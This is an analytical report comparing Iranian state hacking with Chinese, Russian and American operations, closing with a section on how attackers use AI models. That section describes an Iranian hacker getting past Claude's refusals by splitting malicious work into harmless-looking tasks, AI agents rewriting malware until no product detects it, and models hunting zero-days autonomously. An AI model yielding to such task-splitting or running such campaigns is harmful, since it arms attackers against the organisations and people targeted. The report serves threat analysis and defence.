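### Other states' leaks

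Russian hackers leave servers open too. In January 2026 the security company Hunt.io found a browsable folder on a server it attributed, with medium-high confidence, to APT28, a group run by Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. According to *Operation Roundish*, the folder held 61 files, including tools for stealing webmail, the operators' command history and evidence that they were targeting Ukraine's State Migration Service. MuddyWater made almost exactly the same mistake, and also served its files with a simple Python program.

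According to HEAL Security, researchers found a second open folder on the same server, and the exposed material included 2,800 stolen emails and 240 sets of credentials. APT28 kept using the server for more than 500 days after Ukraine's computer emergency team publicly linked it to the group in September 2024, which is at least as careless as anything Charming Kitten did after its own leak.

The GRU has also failed to keep its in-person operations secret. In 2018 the Dutch authorities named four officers they had caught in The Hague trying to break into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from a parked car. One still had a receipt for a taxi from a GRU building to the airport in Moscow. The United States indicted seven Russians in the case, Yuma News Now reported. The Insider's *Hidden Bear* has since identified the hackers of another GRU unit. DomainTools'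 *University Leak Exposes Russia’s Military Cyber Training Pipeline* covers documents from a secret department at Moscow's Bauman University that trains military hackers.

China's largest known leak came from i-Soon, a contractor that hacked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In February 2024 someone posted its internal documents on the code-sharing site GitHub, including chat logs, price lists, product manuals and the names of foreign targets. Like the Charming Kitten files, they show the office routine behind the hacking. Chinese operators also fall for decoys, though MuddyWater recognised the one it met. IBM watched a Chinese espionage group work for days inside two fake companies, where the group stole fake documents and kept strictly to office hours in China.

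The United States has suffered the most damaging leaks. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Other states' hackers soon used one of the exploits, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which caused billions of dollars in damage. The tools also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that waits in the Windows kernel for a signal, as some of UNC1860's implants do. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking documents, and a US court later convicted a former CIA engineer of leaking them.

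The American leaks were worse partly because the leaked tools were better than Iran's. Outsiders who obtain Charming Kitten's files learn about its victims and expenses, but they don't get a hacking tool that works on computers everywhere.

### Worse, or only better publicised?

Publicity explains some of the difference, because the many security companies that watch Iran have a strong incentive to publish what they find. Charming Kitten also runs a large operation, with more than 60 servers and 100 phishing sites in roughly the first half of 2021. If each server had a 2% chance of being left open during the year, the chance of at least one open server among 60 would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. A group with that many servers will sometimes get caught even if its staff are fairly careful.

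Scans of the whole internet for open folders are a somewhat fairer test, because they find a Russian folder as easily as an Iranian one. In early 2026, such folders exposed both Iran's MuddyWater and Russia's APT28. According to Rewterz, researchers also found an open server whose owner had ties to Iran and ran a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Nothing shows that this person worked for the state. These few cases can't establish a rate, but they don't suggest that Iran's hackers are unusually careless.

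Charming Kitten's lapses are harder to excuse because it did not learn from them. It kept leaving stolen data on open servers after IBM had publicised the problem, and in 2025 it left leaked passwords working for weeks. Turla's breach of OilRig was also more serious than an open folder, because a rival service was reading OilRig's operations from the inside. Iran's operational security is therefore probably worse than that of the best Chinese, Russian and American teams, but not clearly worse than APT28's. UNC1860 and Nimbus Manticore seem considerably more careful than Charming Kitten.

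### Does exposure stop them?

Public identification has done little to deter Iranian hackers. In 2021, Wikoff and colleagues had high confidence that Charming Kitten would continue operating despite publicity, and it did. A US indictment has little effect on someone who never intends to travel there. Handala wants the attention and announces its own attacks. Russia's APT28 spent 500 days on a publicly identified server, which suggests that publicity doesn't much deter Russian military hackers either.

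War may have made exposure more dangerous for Iran's hackers. The American and Israeli strikes of late February 2026 targeted senior figures in the IRGC and MOIS, and people on social media claimed that some of the people behind CyberAv3ngers were dead. Fokker and Fernández Provecho couldn't confirm this. Even so, an operator whose name appears in a leaked spreadsheet now has more to fear than trouble travelling abroad.

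Exposure also disrupts the hackers' work, and how much depends on what they lose. Replacing a phishing site takes a few dollars and an hour's work, so Charming Kitten can lose dozens without slowing down. Replacing a kernel driver takes much longer. When Mandiant described UNC1860's implants, it published dozens of file fingerprints along with detection rules, which any organisation could use to search its own servers. UNC1860 then had to change its tools or accept that well-defended victims would find them.

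Hardened targets benefit most from newly published indicators, because their security teams load them into monitoring systems within hours, while a small ministry may never do so. An Iranian group that reuses a server, key or web page from an earlier campaign could set off an alarm at a large technology company on the first day, even if the same items still work against most of its other victims.

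## What Iran, China, Russia and the United States have done to hardened targets

Iranian hackers have broken into a few organisations that had strong defences, or at least could afford them. Comparing those break-ins with the best-known Chinese, Russian and American operations is a better test of skill than any ranking, though governments and companies rarely publish everything about how they were hacked.

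### The US Navy's unclassified network

Iran's first well-known success against a large American target was breaching the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which the Navy and Marine Corps use for everyday unclassified work. It had 800,000 users at 2,500 locations, according to The Washington Times (2014). The hackers got in through a flaw in a public website. Poor security on the network hosting the site then let them move from the web server into the private network and spread to other systems, according to OODA Loop's *Iranians hacked Navy network for four months* (2014).

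Defenders closed the website flaw by October, but the hackers' spyware stayed on the network until November. Gallagher (2014) reported that the hackers had access for nearly four months in 2012, although Breaking Defense's *Navy, Marine Cyber Fought Off All Net Attackers Since 2013* dates the attack to autumn 2013. FCW's *Revisiting the Navy’s blueprint for cyber operations* (2015) reported that they took diagrams of the web portals between the network's unclassified and classified sections. Such diagrams would help someone plan how to get from one section to the other, but nothing published shows that the hackers reached classified systems.

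The Navy removed the hackers in Operation Rolling Tide, its first named defensive cyber operation. Officials called the penetration significant, but the *Wall Street Journal* described the way in as "relatively unsophisticated". The hackers found one neglected website on an enormous network and exploited it effectively. The Navy's cyber commander later said the Navy had fended off every attack on its networks since.

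### Nearly two years at an infrastructure operator

The long Pioneer Kitten intrusion in the Middle East is better evidence of persistence, because the victim fought back. Fortinet's investigation, summarised by The Hacker News (2025), found that in May 2023 the hackers logged in to the victim's VPN with stolen credentials, planted web shells on its public servers and installed three backdoors. From the end of April 2024 they moved into the systems that ran its virtual servers and stole selected email.

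When the operator started shutting the attackers out in November 2024, they added more web shells and two more backdoors. The operator had removed the attackers by mid-December. They then tried to get back in by phishing 11 employees for Microsoft 365 logins and by exploiting flaws in BioTime, a time-management program. Fokker and Fernández Provecho call these flaws zero-days, but that is probably wrong, because the flaws have CVE numbers from 2023 and The Hacker News describes them as known.

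The hackers seem to have been mainly interested in a restricted network that controlled industrial equipment. To get closer to it, they relayed their traffic through a chain of four proxy tools inside the operator's network. Each machine in such a chain passes the traffic to the next, so the traffic reaches a firewall between two segments as a connection from a neighbouring machine that the firewall already allows. The hackers got into a segment with systems next to the restricted network, but Fortinet found no evidence that they entered the restricted network itself.

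Fortinet thought the hackers might have had access since May 2021, which would mean they stayed for more than three and a half years. But they typed commands by hand, made mistakes in them and relied partly on public tools, so a team that monitored its network constantly would probably have caught them much earlier. The separation between networks worked better than the monitoring.

### Defence firms reached through their suppliers

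Nimbus Manticore has attacked organisations that were probably better protected. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins at aerospace, aviation and defence organisations from late 2023 through 2025. The group used its usual fake job offers and also got in through suppliers. El-Banna and colleagues consider suppliers an especially good route into defence contractors, which often spend heavily on security while their suppliers spend less.

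Many large companies give a supplier's staff a virtual desktop, a computer that runs on the company's servers and appears as a window on the supplier's screen. The supplier can then use the one or two programs it needs without having access to the whole network. The hackers stole a supplier's login, used it to open the virtual desktop, and broke out of the restricted session. They reached either the server underneath or neighbouring parts of the network, and continued from there. Such escapes often depend on settings that let a session do more than the company intended, so they don't necessarily require a new flaw.

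Once inside, the group phished IT administrators for more powerful logins. It sometimes read old messages in hacked mailboxes first, to see what the company's genuine password-reset requests looked like. It also tried to steal the hashed passwords of all the company's users, which a Windows network stores on servers called domain controllers. These servers copy the records to one another, so the hackers posed as a domain controller and requested a copy. To do this, they sometimes reset the password of a real controller's own account. This usually broke the server and caused an outage, which is a risk for spies who want to stay hidden for months.

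The group was careful in other ways. Every program it installed after getting in had a different digital fingerprint, even when it put the same backdoor on several machines in one network. It left some backdoors almost inactive for months and used them only after the victim had tried to remove the group. It also sent much of its traffic through encrypted tunnels that left little evidence on the victim's machines. El-Banna and colleagues thought its operational security had improved over the previous year.

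This is probably Iran's best public record against companies with mature security. How good it is is hard to judge, because El-Banna and colleagues don't name any victims or say how long the hackers stayed in any victim's network.

### Stryker and the FBI director's email

On 11 March 2026 Handala wiped devices across Stryker. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the hackers appeared to have sent the remote-wipe command through Microsoft Intune, the company's device-management service. Nobody has confirmed how they got administrator rights, but researchers at Palo Alto Networks suggested phishing or password-stealing malware, according to Obsidian Security's *The kill switch inside Intune*.

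The damage was limited to Stryker's internal Microsoft systems. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that its medical products still worked, as did its services on Amazon's and Google's clouds, which were separate from those systems. Handala claimed to have taken 50 terabytes of data, but this is doubtful because *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reported that Stryker's investigators found no sign of data theft. Stryker had to correct its early statement that there was no malware. By 23 March investigators had found a malicious file that the hackers used to run commands and hide their activity, so the attack took more preparation than sending a wipe command.

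Nothing stopped Handala's wipe. Unit 42's *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026), a letter dated 20 March, reports no hostile activity after 11 March, but the wipe was complete by then. The date of the first break-in isn't public. Stryker was fully operational again by 9 April, and the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results, according to MassDevice (2026).

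The attack shows that Handala can take over the identity system of a large, well-funded company. It is much less clear whether the group could do so where administrators log in with hardware keys. Requiring a second administrator to approve any mass wipe would probably have limited the damage.

The breach of FBI director Kash Patel's email was less impressive than it sounded, because the account was a personal one. Reuters' *Iran-linked hackers claim breach of FBI director's personal email* (2026) reported that Handala published photographs and a purported résumé on 27 March 2026, and that a Justice Department official confirmed the break-in. Fortune (2026) found that many of the records were more than ten years old, and ABC News' *Hackers breached FBI Director Patel's emails prior to tenure as director* (2026) cited sources who said a few dated from 2022. It also reported that it was unclear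 which country had hacked the emails, so Handala may have published material that somebody stole years earlier.

Handala claimed to have classified files and to have brought the FBI's systems "to its knees". The FBI disputed the claim about its systems and said the emails contained no government information, according to CyberScoop's *Iranian hackers, Handala, claim to compromise FBI Director Kash Patel’s personal data* (2026). There is no public account of how the hackers got in or how long they had access. The case provides almost no evidence about Iran's ability to break into the FBI.

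### China's stolen key and copied servers

In 2023 a Chinese group called Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials without their passwords, using a signing key it had stolen from Microsoft. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with that key can make tokens for other people's accounts. Login codes and hardware security keys don't prevent this, because the attacker never has to log in. The stolen key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for business and government email too.

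The hackers got into the mailboxes of 503 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, The Record reported. They could read some accounts for at least six weeks, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. The State Department noticed unusual activity in its mailboxes and alerted Microsoft, which blocked the key.

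Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained the key. The company had created it in 2016, and the operation may have begun in 2021 with a Microsoft engineer's compromised device, according to the security company Duo. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, called the intrusion "preventable" and blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft (quoted in Schneier on Security, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). The hackers still had to recognise what the key could do and build tools to forge tokens with it.

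*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign of break-ins at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. In at least one case the hackers used a zero-day. Investigators often couldn't tell how the hackers had got in, because the break-ins went unnoticed for 393 days on average, by which time many victims had deleted the relevant logs. The hackers kept their backdoors on edge devices and on the servers that manage virtual machines, where ordinary monitoring software doesn't run.

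Like Nimbus Manticore, the Chinese hackers wanted the password records on domain controllers, but their method was much quieter. They used the victim's own management software to clone the domain controller's virtual machine. They could then read the records from the clone without switching it on, so its security software never ran. Yoder and colleagues reproduce a log in which the hackers made the clone and deleted it within half an hour. The real server kept working throughout. Mandiant investigated both campaigns, which makes this one of the fairest available comparisons of Iranian and Chinese technique.

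The Chinese hackers also used genuine credentials to log in to several victims' internal code repositories and download source code, which may help them find more zero-days. Access to a software provider may also give them access to its customers. After a victim had started its investigation, the Chinese hackers installed a backdoor set to stay inactive until a date months away. Iran's Nimbus Manticore matched them on this one point, as it leaves similar reserve backdoors behind. In some cases the Chinese hackers also removed their malware from the live systems, and investigators found it only in old backups.

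### Russia's doctored updates

The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, reached many more victims through SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors other organisations' networks. It isn't known for certain how the SVR's hackers first got in, but they were inside by 2019, and that autumn they tested whether they could change Orion without anyone noticing. They then put a program on the server SolarWinds used to turn its source code into finished software. Whenever the server built Orion, the program swapped in an altered file and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update.

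About 18,000 customers received the altered software, starting in March 2020. The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks before connecting to the hackers' servers. The hackers went further at only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. At some of these, they stole the key that the organisation's login server used to sign tokens and used it to forge logins to its cloud email. They also downloaded some of Microsoft's source code.

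The operation continued in customers' networks for about nine months. It was discovered in December 2020 because the security company FireEye, itself a victim, noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. Installing updates promptly did not protect organisations, because the backdoor was in a genuine, signed update.

The SVR has stayed interested in how companies build software. In September 2023 it began exploiting a flaw in TeamCity, a widely used tool for building software, the same month its maker released a fix.

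### The Equation Group's tools

American operations seldom become public while they are running, so the evidence is mostly tools. In 2015 Kaspersky described the Equation Group, which most analysts believe is part of the NSA, and traced its work back to at least 2001. One tool rewrote the built-in software of hard drives from about a dozen manufacturers. Malware hidden there survived erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system.

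A worm called Fanny helped the group explore networks that weren't connected to the internet. It copied information about them to a hidden area on a USB stick, sent it out when someone plugged the stick into an online computer, and carried commands back the same way. The group also got malware to scientists on a CD of materials from a conference they had attended in Houston. Stuxnet, written for the arrangement of centrifuges at Natanz, is still the standard for an attack tailored to one target.

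The files that the Shadow Brokers leaked give some idea of how such tools worked against a protected company. They included an exploit for Cisco firewalls for which no fix existed, and records of an apparent operation against EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks to the SWIFT payment network. The hackers seem to have gone through its firewalls to the servers that handled payment messages, which would have let them watch many banks from one place. EastNets denied that anyone had broken in. Neither case has a reliable end date, and exposure by outsiders seems to have disrupted the group more than the victims' defences did.

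### Suppliers, identity systems and source code

The stronger states have attacked things that many well-protected organisations all trust: a software update, a signing key or a company that handles payments for dozens of banks. Good patching and hardware keys do little against these methods. When the SVR altered Orion, it gained a choice of 18,000 networks. Iranian groups also exploit trust between companies, but they usually use a supplier's existing login. If the supplier works for one defence firm, the login gets them into only that firm, and they have to start again for the next.

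Iranian groups have run some similar operations. MuddyWater's N-able N-central campaign also went after many customers through one product. In 2023 Microsoft reported that Peach Sandstorm, another Iranian group, had stolen a victim's token-signing key and forged logins to its cloud, as the SVR did after SolarWinds. Nimbus Manticore steals source code too, but El-Banna and colleagues saw it use the code to make phishing campaigns more convincing and don't mention it searching for new flaws. Iranian hackers evidently know these techniques, but there is no public case of them secretly altering a major supplier's software as it was built, or stealing a key that opened accounts at many organisations.

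Impatience probably explains part of this. The SVR spent months inside SolarWinds before any customer installed the backdoor, and a mistake in the build process could have exposed the whole operation. Iranian groups sometimes use their access much sooner for a destructive attack, which ends the spying. A study of 20 Iranian groups by the security company AttackIQ found that espionage groups pass compromised networks on to other operators for such attacks, according to Water Online's *AttackIQ Research Reveals How Iranian Cyber Groups Hand Off Network Access*.

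### The guessed password at Microsoft

A strong objection to this distinction is that Iran's lack of an operation like SolarWinds may not matter much if password guessing is enough to get into a hardened target. In late November 2023 the SVR got into Microsoft, one of the best-defended companies in the world, through a forgotten test account. It guessed the password by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that none of them locks. Iranian groups routinely do the same. Nimbus Manticore sprayed passwords inside its victims' networks, and Peach Sandstorm tried it on thousands of organisations in 2023.

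The test account whose password the hackers guessed had no second login factor, and it gave them control of an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems. They used this application to create others that had permission to read any mailbox. They then read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, after about seven weeks. By March it had found that they were using secrets from the stolen emails to try to get further in, and that they had reached some source code and internal systems.

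Iranian hackers have done several of these things elsewhere. Nimbus Manticore is good at spotting excessive permissions that people have forgotten about. Soon after entering some networks, it found misconfigured digital certificate templates and used them to impersonate users with more privileges. It also stole the credentials of accounts that link a company's own network to its Microsoft cloud. In a 2023 attack that Microsoft linked to MuddyWater, hackers used an application's permissions to get into a victim's mailboxes and also deleted servers and storage. Yoder and colleagues saw the BRICKSTORM hackers use the same mailbox technique and noted that many groups now do.

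Iran also has experience using one victim's email against the next, since Nimbus Manticore used compromised companies to attack others in the same industry. Iran hasn't publicly shown that it can use a forgotten application to get from a test environment into the corporate systems of a major technology company, or that it can do all of this in sequence while a first-rate security team is watching. To avoid standing out, the SVR hackers limited their guesses to a small number of accounts from the start and sent them through ordinary home internet connections.

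An Iranian team that had found the same account could plausibly have got into Microsoft's email. It would probably have been less likely than the SVR to stay there for seven weeks, especially if it had caused an outage like the one Nimbus Manticore caused. The objection is therefore right about corporate email, where one forgotten account can undo expensive defences. It doesn't show that Iran is as capable as Russia, because the SVR chose the simplest method that worked and had already shown with SolarWinds that it could do something far harder.

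### The four states on five measures

The table gives a case for each state on each measure of skill. Exploiting published flaws quickly matters less to states that have a good supply of zero-days.

| Measure | Iran | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Weak: Pioneer Kitten used known BioTime flaws when the infrastructure operator shut it out | Strong: at least one zero-day in BRICKSTORM | Strong: exploited Follina before Microsoft fixed it | Strongest: several zero-days in Stuxnet |
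| Speed with published flaws | Good: Charming Kitten attacked Zoho ManageEngine the day demonstration code appeared | Very good: attacked SharePoint from 7 July 2025, a day before Microsoft's first fix and about two weeks before the complete one | Good: attacked TeamCity in the month of the fix | Unclear: the Equation Group's Cisco exploit worked before there was a fix |
| Deception of people | Strong: Charming Kitten's 2025 approaches to Israeli academics | Seldom needed: Storm-0558 forged its tokens | Strong: the fake State Department official who wrote to Keir Giles | Strong: the Equation Group's conference CD |
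| Stealth after entry | Mixed: about 21 months at the infrastructure operator, but Nimbus Manticore caused outages | Very strong: 393 days on average in BRICKSTORM | Very strong: about nine months in SolarWinds customers' networks | Strongest: the Equation Group hid malware inside hard drives |
| Secrecy of the operation | Weak: Turla watched OilRig's work from the inside | Mixed: BRICKSTORM reused no control domains between victims, but i-Soon's files leaked | Mixed: SolarWinds stayed secret for months, but APT28 left a server open | Strong until the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools |

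## What AI models add to Iranian attacks

Iran has few hacking specialists, and AI models can now do much of a specialist's work. Since 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have caught Iranian groups using their models, mostly to do familiar work faster. No public case shows an Iranian group using AI to find a new flaw, although less experienced hackers elsewhere have.

### From banned accounts to a private gateway

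In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers. According to IntelFusions, the group had used ChatGPT to look up default passwords for industrial controllers and to draft scripts for Modbus, a protocol that many controllers use. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) notes that OpenAI also reported that another Iranian group, Storm-0817, had used ChatGPT to translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian. A search engine and an ordinary translation service could have done much of this.

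By early 2026 Iranian groups were also writing malware with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) noted that attackers using AI had become more productive in research, deception and malware development. Charming Kitten had used Google's Gemini to write and debug code for its tools. It had also given Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona and a story that would get the target to reply. MuddyWater had experimented with using Gemini to write code that transfers files and runs commands remotely.

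Researchers have found signs of AI help in Iranian malware. Group-IB saw emojis in four debugging messages in CHAR, MuddyWater's Telegram backdoor. Human programmers rarely put emojis there, so Group-IB thought an operator had used a model's code without cleaning it up. Check Point found signs of AI-assisted development in MiniFast, a Nimbus Manticore backdoor. In April 2026 Ababil of Minab, a supposed activist group probably tied to the MOIS, reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script that listed and deleted databases at Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service.

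Google published more findings in September 2026. Kahan reported that Charming Kitten had started using models to help develop its attack infrastructure and was experimenting with reverse-engineering software licensing systems to try to get around corporate defences. Reverse engineering is a step towards finding flaws, but Kahan doesn't mention any found this way.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian hacker used Claude through free accounts across 16 one-person organisations to build phishing pages and a Windows program called SECOMS64, which recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and stole passwords saved in Chrome. The campaign targeted people inside Iran. The hacker also designed tools to copy Microsoft 365 mailboxes using login tokens already stored on a victim's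 computer. These tools would work even if the victim logged in with a security key.

Claude refused nine out of ten of this hacker's openly malicious requests. The hacker then split the work into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over small sessions, and the safeguards worked less consistently. Anthropic saw the hacker use Claude to build and test the tools, but not to run live attacks.

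A second Iranian actor modified a public program for stealing Windows passwords. It also built a system that renamed parts of the code and added dummy functions, probably to make the malware harder to analyse. A third compiled a list of published flaws in ships' satellite terminals, Cisco communications equipment and industrial products. The work is competent but no more advanced than what Iranian groups had done without AI.

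### What Recorded Future found, and what it didn't

In November 2026, Recorded Future reported that CyberAv3ngers seemed to have brought AI into its own infrastructure. On servers that the group's operators probably use, the company found a configuration file for LiteLLM, a free program that gives access to several AI models through one interface. The company also found chat applications set up for Persian speakers. LiteLLM lets a team share access to models and switch to another one if a provider closes an account.

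Recorded Future also saw connections between servers that host Claude and servers that the group uses to hide its traffic. It hasn't confirmed any specific misuse of Claude. The connections alone don't show what an operator was doing, which could have been writing an attack script or translating a document.

The finding drew attention because of a recent attack on French supermarkets. On 11 and 12 October 2026, somebody changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops, causing fires and food losses estimated at tens of millions of euros. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC's cyber command, and Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers is probably part of that unit. But Recorded Future has not independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI played any role in them, according to Sabin. It also hasn't established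 whether the hackers are preparing another attack, although it described some of their servers in late November as "primed for use".

### Faster work, borrowed expertise and new flaws

AI can help hackers do familiar work faster, give them expertise they lack, or find software flaws that nobody knew about (zero-days). A hardened target, such as a company that requires security keys and installs patches within two days, faces little extra risk from better phishing emails, but it could be in serious trouble if Iran had a steady supply of zero-days.

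Iran's use of AI to speed up familiar work is well documented. Recorded Future concluded in July 2026 that AI had very likely accelerated Iran's existing capabilities rather than created new ones. Iranian hackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords, wiping data and misusing legitimate business software, all of which they had used before they had AI.

The evidence that AI gives attackers expertise they lack is weaker, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection. Claroty executive Sean Tufts told Sabin that the company had used AI to recreate six months of manual research into Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, with about $6 worth of usage. The attackers in France had targeted similar equipment. The security company CloudSEK said that AI could take an attacker from an idea to a list of reachable American industrial devices with known default passwords in under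 five minutes.

Tufts's figures imply that the research went roughly 2,200 times as fast, taking 28 minutes instead of six months of full-time work (about 1,040 hours). But research is only part of an operation. If hackers need another three months to get access, test the attack and prepare their servers, the whole operation shrinks from nine months to about three, making it only three times as fast. Claroty's staff are also specialists who had already done the research once, so they knew what to ask for and could recognise a wrong answer. An Iranian team new to refrigeration would probably have needed longer.

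It is still quite plausible that AI supplied expertise for the refrigeration attacks. In May 2026 a group calling itself Cyber Isnaad Front sabotaged an Israeli industrial refrigeration system, which required knowledge of both Windows programming and the physics of refrigerants, a combination few hackers have. An Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand such equipment quickly. But Recorded Future found no direct evidence of AI in the May attack, and Iran has plenty of refrigeration engineers whom the IRGC could consult.

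The expertise hackers get from AI also has limits. In January 2026 HarfangLab, a French security company, described RedKitten, a campaign that targeted Iranian human rights activists and had similarities to the work of an IRGC-aligned group. The hackers had used AI to build the malware quickly, but HarfangLab thought this didn't make up for hasty assembly and a "lack of deep technical understanding".

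There is no public evidence that an Iranian group has found a new flaw with AI, but others have. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a post by a Google analyst, reports that in May 2026 Google identified criminals using a zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI's help, the first such case it had found.

In a more worrying case described by Anthropic, a Chinese-speaking team that included at least two undergraduates ran Claude around the clock on the software of network and security appliances. The system took each program apart, looked for likely vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the team's lab. One part of the project produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Separately, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and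 broke into at least four websites.

None of these Anthropic cases involved the company's most capable models. Iran surely has undergraduates as able as the two in China, so lack of talent is no longer a good explanation for its absence from this list. Its groups may be slow to adopt the method, or they may be using it where outsiders can't see it.

| Kind of help | Evidence for Iran | Evidence elsewhere |
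|---|---|---|
| Familiar work done faster | Strong: phishing messages, translation, malware code | Strong for states, criminals and activists |
| Expertise the group lacked | Plausible but unconfirmed: industrial and refrigeration equipment | Strong: the French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 organisations |
| New flaws | None public | Several cases, including the Chinese-speaking team |

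OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can report only what happens on their own services. When a hacker builds malware with Claude, Anthropic may be able to follow the work step by step, so using an American company's service is poor operational security. If a team downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no AI company would learn of it. The more careful Iranian groups may therefore be using AI more than the companies' reports show.

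### What the best models can do

The strongest public evidence of what AI can do against a well-designed network is *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The paper describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design had been reviewed. The network had no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find its own route.

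OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

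Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The AI Security Institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. The result is still a large advance since April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on an easier simulated network called The Last Ones. The institute found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

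Results on real products are more mixed. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, had the model look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC responded to the institute's test by calling on organisations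 to reassess their resilience now.

### The case that AI removes Iran's main weakness

Iran has struggled to find software flaws mainly because its small contractors can't spare people for months of research. But they can leave a model running overnight. If AI lets them do this research with little human labor, Iran will lose much of the disadvantage that kept it from using zero-days.

Google and Anthropic both say AI is narrowing the gap between state hackers and attackers with fewer resources. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported Google's warning in September. Anthropic goes further and writes that AI has "leveled the playing field" between criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers. Both companies sell AI and benefit if it seems powerful, although Anthropic supports its claim with detailed cases.

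American companies can close Iranian accounts, but they can't cut off access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

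The institute reached these figures by comparing models on the same tests. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Safeguards rarely hindered the tests. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few tasks until the testers asked again. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude models.

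If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. The institute warns against such projections. Its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026, and it considers its evidence on long attacks weaker than its evidence on short tasks. In mid-2026 GLM-5.2 still stalled partway through The Last Ones. Even if open-weight models took a year or two to catch up, that would only postpone the problem.

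Running a large model takes expensive chips, which sanctions make hard for Iran to buy. But the IRGC would need only enough for one research team, and it could rent or steal computing power. Kahan reported that Google found a Chinese espionage group running open-weight models in its victims' cloud accounts. The French-speaking activist whom Anthropic caught spent a month using other customers' stolen API keys, which are codes that give software access to a paid AI service.

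### The case that the gap stays

The stronger states have the same models and more skilled people to direct them. Anthropic caught a Russian operation that it linked to Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group that broke into Microsoft in 2023. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if any could, rewrote and rebuilt it until none could. They also researched and registered website addresses for phishing, set up the servers and sent the emails. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

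Chinese groups are also ahead of what anyone has documented in Iran, where the known cases look like the work of individual programmers with a good AI assistant. Besides the team that was looking for zero-days, Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware. The security company Bitdefender counted seven families of remote-access tools in that collection.

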